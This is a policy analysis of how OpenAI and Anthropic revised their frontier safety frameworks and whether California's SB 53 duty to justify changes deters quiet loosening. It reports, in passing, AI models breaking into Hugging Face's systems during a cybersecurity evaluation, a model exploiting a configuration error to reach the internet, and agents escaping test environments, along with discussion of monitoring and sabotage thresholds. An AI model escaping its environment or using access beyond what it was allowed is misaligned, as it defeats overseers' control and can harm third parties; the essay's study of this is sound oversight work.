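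OpenAI also left a second way for competitors' behaviour to affect its decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other factors, the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly at that stage. If the group gave this factor a lot of weight, it could accept weaker safeguards without anyone formally using the clause.

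Critics were unimpressed by the four conditions. Gary Marcus, who has long criticised OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone". He has a point, but OpenAI could already revise the framework whenever it liked. In the clause, it at least states in advance one circumstance in which it might loosen its commitments, and promises to acknowledge doing so.

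For the same reason, SB 53 would do little about the clause. A developer that used such a clause in its statutory framework would be applying the framework as written, not modifying it, so it would have no legal duty to publish a justification. OpenAI promises to acknowledge the adjustment but sets no deadline for doing so. It does not mention the clause in its main posts about the development and release of Astra, its first Critical model, in August and September 2026.

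#### What the change list left out

OpenAI ended the 2025 version of its framework with a list of twelve "key changes". Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company, noticed a change missing from the list and wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." In the 2023 version, OpenAI said it would test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) to be as good as possible at a dangerous task. The 2025 version drops this general requirement and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights.

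The nearest item on the list is the sixth, in which OpenAI wrote that it was giving "more detail" on how it draws out a model's capabilities, and that it would consider a range of techniques. A reader who saw only the list would probably think OpenAI had tightened its framework.

The list also omits a change in when OpenAI tests its models. The 2023 version called for tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. The 2025 version requires tests before deployment, and during development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk at that stage. This removed the fixed minimum frequency for tests during training, although OpenAI emphasised in the announcement that automated tests would let it evaluate models more often, which may be true in practice.

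OpenAI could have defended its change to the fine-tuning requirement. If outsiders can't fine-tune a model, they can't use fine-tuning to make it more dangerous, and tests should reflect what attackers can do. The usual reply is that someone might steal the weights. Knowing how close a model is to a dangerous threshold is also useful, whoever has access to it. A public debate about this would have been worthwhile, but OpenAI did not start one because it never told readers that it had changed the requirement.

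Adler said he was happy to see OpenAI update the framework, and that doing so was probably a lot of work which "wasn't strictly required". Fortune quoted his criticism of the omission the day after OpenAI published the framework. For a company this closely watched, the chance that somebody notices even a technical loosening may already be high. But Adler had worked at OpenAI and knew what to look for, and we can't infer much from one caught omission about how many others went unnoticed.

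SB 53 would probably not have forced OpenAI to disclose the reduction in testing if the company had published the same documents under the act. OpenAI gave reasons for its revision as a whole, and the act does not require a separate reason for each change. The Attorney General might argue that omitting the reduction made OpenAI's list of changes misleading. OpenAI could answer that it introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it never claimed the list was complete, and that it had published the whole new text. The duty to publish a justification might therefore not have prevented the clearest example of a quiet loosening in the record, unless courts read "justification" more strictly than the text suggests.

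### A second OpenAI framework in May 2026

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework. The company wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. In the new document, OpenAI designates it as its statutory framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must have under the EU's Code of Practice.

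Anthropic had already split its commitments between two documents in December 2025, with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Both developers therefore have one document that the justification duty covers and another that it probably doesn't.

OpenAI put some demanding commitments only in its Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework describes a level of cyber capability almost identical to Critical, called Tier 3, but has no explicit rule to halt development at that level. It does commit OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. It also has no clause about releases by rival developers.

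The new document's wording on outside experts is also looser. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them. In the Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it "will work with" third parties to evaluate models, though only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such evaluation is available and feasible. OpenAI also warns in the new document that most of its risk tiers for loss of control are exploratory and may change substantially. One would expect this wording from a company that wants to avoid promises it might have to withdraw in public, but also from lawyers writing any document that the company must legally follow.

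In other respects the legal document is broader than the voluntary one. It treats harm as severe from about 50 deaths, as SB 53 does, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties. It also covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, thirteen months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. The most likely explanation is that the EU's Code requires signatories to address harmful manipulation. The commitment is weak, because OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory, sets no tiers, and repeats its view that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. Still, by specifying the risk, the regulator got it back into a public framework, though not into routine testing. A requirement to justify the removal would have produced an explanation that OpenAI had already written voluntarily.

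OpenAI also wrote the justification duty into its framework. The company will present material updates to two boards for oversight, record the changes and justifications in a changelog, and publish it within 30 days. The changelog goes slightly beyond what SB 53 requires. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary, so its lawyers will probably have considerable influence over what counts as material.

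It is unclear what OpenAI used as its statutory framework between January 1, when SB 53 took effect, and late May. If it was the Preparedness Framework, replacing it was arguably a material modification, because the enforceable document would no longer have included the rule on halting development. In its announcement, OpenAI said it published the new framework to show how its practices align with new laws, but it didn't discuss replacing one statutory framework with another or omitting any commitments. This concern largely disappears if OpenAI had been using a different document, or if the Preparedness Framework still counts because the new framework refers to it.

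### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a different, unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

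OpenAI went further on August 18, when it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI said that the breach, the evidence about Astra and the rapid progress of its internal research together called for a broader approach than the current framework. It told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face.

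No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December 2026. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged it safe enough to release under the framework. The words "Preparedness Framework" in that post still linked to the April 2025 announcement. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify how it documents the safety of training runs, but did not specify whether this was the promised rewrite. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* described stricter practices set out in another OpenAI post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, but mentioned no new framework. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels to rate its newest models that month.

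In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It then released Astra on September 3 under the old text, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it did explain in its posts which safeguards it thought a Critical model needed. But it had not published a Critical standard in its framework beforehand, so outsiders could not check those safeguards against one.

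Judging by OpenAI's practices, the direction so far has been towards tightening. By its own account, the company:

- stopped some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until August 28
- isolated risky work more strictly from the internet
- began to monitor all training and evaluation that involves tools for its more capable models, at a cost of roughly 20 percent of the computing power it monitors
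- paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from September 20 to October 1, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access
- held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards

Some revisions made up for earlier weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

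The new text might still loosen a commitment. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Now that the company sells such a model, it will presumably replace that requirement with a standard for developing and selling Critical models. The new standard could be strict, but readers will need to check whether the new text keeps anything like the old requirement and whether it keeps the rival-release clause.

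OpenAI's justification for the rewrite was prompt, detailed and partly embarrassing to the company. SB 53 probably didn't require any of it, because the Preparedness Framework is no longer the document OpenAI designates to comply with the law. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does apply to the posts justifying the rewrite, which gives readers some protection. But a company has good reason to explain itself when it is tightening its rules, so OpenAI's openness in August is weak evidence of what it would do when loosening them.

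### What a comparison across January 2026 can show

Disclosure seems to have been common already. Anthropic and OpenAI made four revisions before 2026, and three of them loosened part of the framework. Each of those three times, the company published some kind of change list, though no law required it. SB 53 therefore has less to add at these companies than at one that discloses nothing. The law could still keep them from disclosing less later, but a comparison would show that effect only if similar companies without the duty started disclosing less.

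Neither company appears to have rushed to loosen its framework before the duty began, either. Anthropic issued no new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy between May 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI kept its April 2025 framework throughout. If their executives had expected the duty to be a serious obstacle, autumn 2025, after SB 53 had passed, would have been a good time to loosen the frameworks. Perhaps they planned no changes, or realised that a voluntary policy would remain outside the law anyway.

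A statistical test could show very little with so few revisions. Even if three of the last four revisions before January 2026 had loosened commitments and none of the next four had, the difference could be due to chance. If the duty had no effect and the three loosenings were scattered at random among the eight revisions, all three would fall in the first four about 7 percent of the time (4 of the 56 possible arrangements). The real uncertainty is greater, because the same executives make several of these decisions and companies copy one another. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledged in its 2025 framework that Meta's framework had informed its criteria and that its new reports paralleled Anthropic's.

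More data would not solve the larger problem, which is that several other things changed at about the same time.

Rising capabilities probably made loosening more attractive. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It deployed its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026 and its first with Critical cyber capability in September. A promise to halt or delay a dangerous model is easy to keep until such a model exists, and then becomes much harder. If developers loosened more after January 2026, rising capabilities could be the reason, and developers might have loosened even more without the duty to justify changes publicly.

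Security incidents pushed developers toward stricter safety rules. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its models broke into another company's systems, and very likely would have done so without SB 53. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. A lawsuit like that gives a developer good reasons not to weaken its safety rules, whether or not it must publish a justification for doing so.

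The EU's Code of Practice, which has its own rule on explaining changes, began to apply five months before SB 53. OpenAI uses a single document for both, so it is hard to tell which one influenced a given sentence unless only one covers the subject, as with manipulation.

Before 2026, each of the two companies had one main framework. Now each has two, so a researcher has to decide which one to compare with the old version. If a company weakens an ambitious voluntary policy but keeps a modest statutory framework unchanged, a researcher who looks only at statutory frameworks will find no loosening. Looking at voluntary policies would reveal plenty, but in documents that the justification duty doesn't cover.

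It might be more useful to compare promises made by the same company after January 2026. If developers weakened voluntary promises more often than similar ones in their statutory frameworks, that would be some evidence of deterrence, since both kinds of promise face the same competition, incidents and news coverage. The comparison would still be biased, because lawyers can put the promises that are easiest to keep in the statutory document, and those would last longer whatever the law required. It also couldn't separate the effect of having to explain a change from the effect of having to follow the framework.

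Researchers have begun to measure frameworks systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It compares companies with one another and with an ideal, but doesn't compare old versions with new ones. Because it dates from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, it could still serve as a baseline if someone scored later versions the same way. Researchers would need to report each criterion separately, since several small improvements might offset an important loosening in the total score.

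Qualitative comparisons reveal some problems that scores miss. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and gave no details of its capability tests. A scorer who only checked whether a framework contained thresholds and tests could miss both problems. Adler's discovery likewise came from remembering the old requirement and looking for it in the new text.

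Even an ideal comparison of published versions can't show how often the duty to justify changes publicly deters developers from loosening their commitments, because published loosenings are the cases in which deterrence failed. Suppose an executive proposes dropping a test, and the company abandons the proposal after somebody asks how it would explain the change. Outsiders would see an unchanged framework, just as they would if nobody had suggested a change.

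Evidence about abandoned proposals to loosen a framework would have to come from inside the companies. Former employees could describe them, drafts and committee minutes could emerge in a lawsuit, or Illinois's auditors may come across some. A legislature that wanted to know whether the justification requirement works could ask such auditors to count the proposals a company considered and dropped, and to record why it dropped them.

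## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the promise to stop training or deploying models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks. Anthropic published its reasons the same day, and Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, published his own. The law probably required neither explanation, but together they went further than its justification duty would have required. The prospect of explaining the change to a well-informed and critical audience did not stop Anthropic from making it.

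### The old promise and its escape clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. It paired thresholds for dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

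Under the policy, if Anthropic needed ASL-3 safeguards it did not have, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any comparable or stronger model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

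These detailed rules covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025. It had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. In version 2.1, which was otherwise stricter, it had withdrawn a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. The promise to pause at higher levels therefore depended on the general commitment and on a rule that Anthropic would describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

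In a footnote that applied to the whole policy, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that it would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

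*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of this escape clause. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cover any competitor without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's change log for that version describes eleven notable changes but does not mention this one, so Anthropic first weakened its nearly unconditional pause commitment fairly quietly.

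### What changed on February 24

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Several of Anthropic's former commitments are now only recommendations.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | If required safeguards are not ready, subject to the escape clause | Only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
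| Security for the most capable models | At least enough to stop theft by states | The same level, as a recommendation to the industry |
| AI research | One threshold at replacing an entry-level researcher, another at doubling the pace of progress | Only the threshold at doubling the pace of progress |
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
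| Plans for stronger safeguards | To follow in later versions | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

The security level in the second row is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to argue in writing, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. The change to the AI research thresholds also removed this duty. Version 3.0 instead recommends that all developers make a similar argument, both at the higher AI research threshold and at a new threshold for models that have the opportunity to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic expects to follow the recommendation on sabotage but does not guarantee that it will.

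In return, Anthropic agreed to assess the overall risk from its models in its Risk Reports and explain whether their benefits justify it. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create the risk anyway, it must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model passes the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at a similar cost, but it doesn't have to delay a model to do so.

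Anthropic kept much of the old policy, including a senior officer responsible for it, a channel for anonymous complaints, and a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its procedures. It loosened its promises about future models, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The most important change is that Anthropic no longer has to wait when it is unsure about its rivals. Suppose it is about to finish a model that can automate AI research, but it lacks the required safeguards and cannot tell how close its competitors are. Version 2.2 would have required it to wait, because the escape clause applied only if a rival was at or near the threshold. Version 3.0 lets it continue, because it requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have strong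 safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met. The delay requirement also covers only models that pass the AI research threshold, so a model that could help design a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger a delay.

### An explanation that left out the main change

Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in version 3.0 of the policy. Yet Anthropic never mentions pausing in its announcement. It explains at length why it restructured the policy and describes the new commitments as "more realistic", but a reader who did not know the old policy could easily miss that the implied commitments to pause were gone.

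The change log is no clearer. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to use the log to record any differences from the previous version. The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. Anthropic's policy page offers marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for the small revisions that followed 3.0, but not for 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a readable table of the commitments it withdrew.

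Anthropic officials told TIME magazine about the change, and the company wrote in the introduction to the new policy that it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations. Karnofsky was more direct in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, where he wrote that he expected some people to be upset about the loss of hard commitments and that he took significant responsibility for it. But if Anthropic had submitted only its official announcement as a justification under SB 53, it would probably have complied with the law without plainly telling the public what it had withdrawn.

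### The argument that pausing alone would not help

Anthropic's main official reason for removing the commitment is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

This is a serious argument, and some of Anthropic's critics accept it. It holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers that would overtake it and its research is useful enough to outweigh the risk from its own models. Both conditions are uncertain but at least plausible.

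The argument is weaker as a reason for this particular revision, because the escape clause in the old policy's footnote already dealt with careless rivals. Anthropic wrote that the old policy required safeguards "without regard to whether" other developers had them. This leaves out the escape clause and makes the policy sound less flexible than it was. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

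One reply is that the clause would have been hard to use honestly because, as Williams and Freund argue, invoking it would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. But version 3.0 does not remove this incentive, because Anthropic can still use the same argument to justify continuing. As a safeguard, version 3.0 adds a requirement that Anthropic then compare itself with its competitors in a Risk Report and get approval from its board and Trust.

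Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. As an example, its announcement cited a RAND report that called Security Level 5 "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. But the level that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was roughly Security Level 4. The example is relevant because the old policy had allowed that a higher level might be necessary, but it does not show that Level 4 was unachievable.

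Karnofsky made the stronger case. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect those models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting their use so much that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either. He wrote that a pause might be worthwhile if it alarmed the rest of the world into acting, but that without strong evidence of danger, Anthropic would more likely seem to be crying wolf.

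The two accounts also differ on what prompted the change. Anthropic's official policy attributes it to a collective action problem, while Karnofsky wrote that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the causes, while Karnofsky said that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news and that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. People in one company can support the same decision for different reasons, but a law that requires "a justification" will usually produce the one the company has approved, which may not be the one that persuaded the decision-makers.

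Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They acknowledge that the company has taken some steps and faces a difficult political climate, but think its own reasoning implies it should do more.

### The argument that strict thresholds distort judgement

The other reason concerns how Anthropic judged its own models. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky wrote that this put "distortive pressures" on its risk assessments. In Williams and Freund's summary, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk.

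This reason is more believable than the argument about rivals, because a company gains little by falsely claiming that its own rules tempted it to understate danger. The official announcement omits this reason and says only that thresholds proved ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.

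Anthropic's record fits Karnofsky's account. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. A sceptic will note that Anthropic removed a limit just as its models were approaching it. Anthropic could answer that the threshold wasn't protecting anyone, because its own staff could no longer apply it.

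The old policy already dealt with ambiguity by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 without being sure it needed to. The rule worked while obeying it was manageable. The problem with the next level was therefore probably less the vague threshold than how burdensome the consequences of crossing it were.

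Removing those consequences is one way to relieve the pressure, but letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold could also relieve it. Version 3.0 does this only in part, by requiring outside review in narrow circumstances. That review and the remaining duties to delay apply only if Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the AI research threshold, so the company still has a reason to decide that it has not.

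### What the promise achieved before Anthropic dropped it

Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 with the model-evaluation group METR, and he never expected the commitments to be unbreakable. He wanted companies to work hard on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly associated with safety. That embarrassment is close to the audience cost that a justification duty relies on.

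According to Karnofsky, the RSP worked for ASL-3. Researchers prioritized filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons largely because the policy required them. Many departments then had to cooperate to run the filters cheaply, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and get partner companies to use the filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure it was worth all the effort.

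The policy did not have the same effect on preparations for ASL-4. Karnofsky wrote that the goals were daunting and abstract, and that the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

Karnofsky has an interest in showing that his early work succeeded and that his rewrite was necessary. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if public embarrassment harms a developer, but less than a long pause would. Version 2.2 estimated that ASL-3 security would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, which is a large burden but one a company can bear. Having to explain itself would need to hurt Anthropic far more to make it accept a pause of several years.

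### How informed readers responded

Major newspapers and magazines mostly reported the revision as a retreat. TIME wrote that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy, and the Wall Street Journal wrote in its headline that the company "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Specialists were more divided. Williams and Freund say they first reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Their view improved after they studied the policy more closely. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures, and they preferred the last option. They remained concerned that Anthropic largely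 assesses its own work, and that other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding other measures.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an article in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still concluded that it had broken promises people had relied on and had made future trust and coordination harder. He also objected that Anthropic was now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first, whereas the old clause applied when someone else had already crossed them.

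Much of the anger was about how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once accused a critic of not having read the policy, saying it made the conditions for a pause "very clear". Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been defending the claim that the conditions were clear, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them.

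Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He thought the company and many of its staff, including himself, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound much firmer than they were. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but said he had seen few specific examples of promises that people had relied on.

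Some people outside the company supported the change. The researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as a step towards an international agreement, which he no longer thought plausible. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but warned TIME that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

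### Whether the explanation softened the reaction

The explanation seems to have persuaded some readers that the new policy was sensible, but it did much less to persuade them that Anthropic had behaved well. Habryka, for example, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promises.

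This differs from the survey experiments on presidents, in which giving a reason removed most or all of the penalty for backing down. The kind of reason may explain the difference. The presidents had new information, which excuses changing course without casting doubt on the original promise. Anthropic cited some things it had learned, such as how ambiguous its tests would be. But much of its argument was that the promise had been unrealistic, and people who had warned of this in 2023 asked why the company had made it.

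Anthropic's explanation also came with new policies, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Williams and Freund took a more positive view because they largely agreed with Anthropic's justification and thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports helped make up for the lost commitment. A developer may also lose little by breaking a promise to people who already doubted it. Williams and Freund were less concerned than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

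The main penalty from people who had believed the pause commitment was that they now discount what Anthropic says. Mowshowitz wrote that the company should describe itself as "intending" to do things and stop using the word "committed". If many people agree with him, the Risk Reports and Roadmap will earn Anthropic less trust than similar promises did in 2023.

These reactions come from a small group of people who follow AI safety closely and chose to write about it. They don't show how customers or investors responded, or how the same readers would have reacted to a silent change, which is needed to measure the softening. Several critics said that an unannounced retreat would have been worse.

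### Why SB 53 probably required no justification

The pause commitment was in the RSP, which Anthropic had kept as a voluntary policy when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to comply with SB 53. Removing the commitment did not in itself modify the FCF, so SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to justify the removal.

If Anthropic had also materially changed the FCF on February 24, it would have had until March 26 to publish the new version with a justification. It is not clear whether the FCF has changed since December. Anthropic's policy page lists dated versions of the RSP but not of the FCF.

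According to Anthropic's announcement, the FCF describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from sabotage by AI or loss of control over it. It sorts models into tiers by capability and explains Anthropic's approach to safeguards, how the company protects model weights, and how it responds to safety incidents.

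SB 53 is broader than the new RSP in one respect. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks, and the old policy's references to cyber operations, without explanation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all three, so a developer can't simply leave them out of its statutory framework. The EU's rules had a similar effect on OpenAI's coverage of manipulation.

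The FCF may be weak in the areas where the old RSP was demanding. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions no circumstances in which it would stop training or deploying a model, and SB 53 does not require it to specify any. Anthropic described the act as formalising achievable practices that responsible developers already followed. A framework built from existing practices contains few promises that will become very hard to keep, so a developer will seldom need to loosen it or justify doing so.

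The timing is also suggestive. Drake Thomas said that employees had wide access to drafts much like version 3.0 for at least three months before its release, or since about late November. Anthropic must therefore have been considering the rewrite when it published a separate document for SB 53 in December. If it had instead used version 2.2 of the RSP as its SB 53 document, the Attorney General could have enforced the pause commitment from January 1, and removing the commitment in February would have triggered the justification duty.

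Anthropic may not have been trying to avoid the public justification requirement. It said it wanted to keep the RSP focused on the most severe risks and not expand it to cover every legal obligation, and OpenAI later made the same split. Still, Anthropic could remove its best-known safety promise without triggering the requirement.

The case is a poor test of SB 53's legal force because the act's duty to justify changes did not apply, but it is informative about publicity. If the duty had applied, Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish its new policy and a reason for the change. It published both on the first day, so the act would hardly have made the change more visible. The duty might have made Anthropic's lawyers more cautious, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applied to the announcement anyway. It could also have added legal risk if a court found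 the justification inadequate, but the act sets no standard for adequacy.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. It answered some of the criticism, but none of the revisions restored the commitment to pause.

Anthropic came closest to restoring the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2. In a new passage, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not require a delay. Anthropic said it added this clarification in response to readers' comments and that it had always been free to pause. The passage may reassure people who thought Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but it does not oblige the company to do anything.

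Version 3.2, later in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic evaluates its own work, and it allows outside review well before a model passes the AI research threshold.

In May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model meets it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic thus lowered the harm required but arguably raised the ability required, so it is hard to say whether the change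 loosened the policy overall.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July 8, has a much fuller change log than version 3.0 and explains most of its changes separately. One change reduces internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all employees with ordinary clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted version. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Another change adds scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from a public report.

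Version 3.4 also made the AI research threshold harder to reach. Under version 3.1, the threshold was met if a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without it. Version 3.4 adds that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly.

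The same rate of progress can count as a doubled pace by version 3.1's measure but not by version 3.4's. Suppose that without AI's help, progress would now have slowed to fivefold a year, that the fastest sustained rate in the past was ninefold a year, and that AI has raised the actual rate to 25-fold a year. Progress multiplies from year to year, so two years at the fivefold rate would give 25-fold progress, and AI has doubled the pace by version 3.1's measure. Version 3.4's measure also requires one year's progress to match two years at the ninefold rate, which is 81-fold, so AI has not doubled the pace by that measure.

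Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. If AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might continue steadily and never accelerate. This reason is specific enough for outsiders to debate. But the same threshold also determines when Anthropic must delay a model because it is in the lead or its rivals have strong safeguards. By raising it, Anthropic narrowed the few commitments to delay that remained after the February rewrite.

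## Ways to relax safeguards without publishing a revision

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a justification only when it materially changes the text of the safety framework the law requires. A developer that does less for safety without changing the text doesn't have to justify it. By making open revisions less attractive, the requirement might push developers towards less visible ways of loosening their safeguards.

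Halden, the invented company that promised to have outside biologists test each new model for six weeks, would have at least three of these:

- It could read its own wording narrowly, for example by deciding that it only ever meant the promise for models that can also plan laboratory work.
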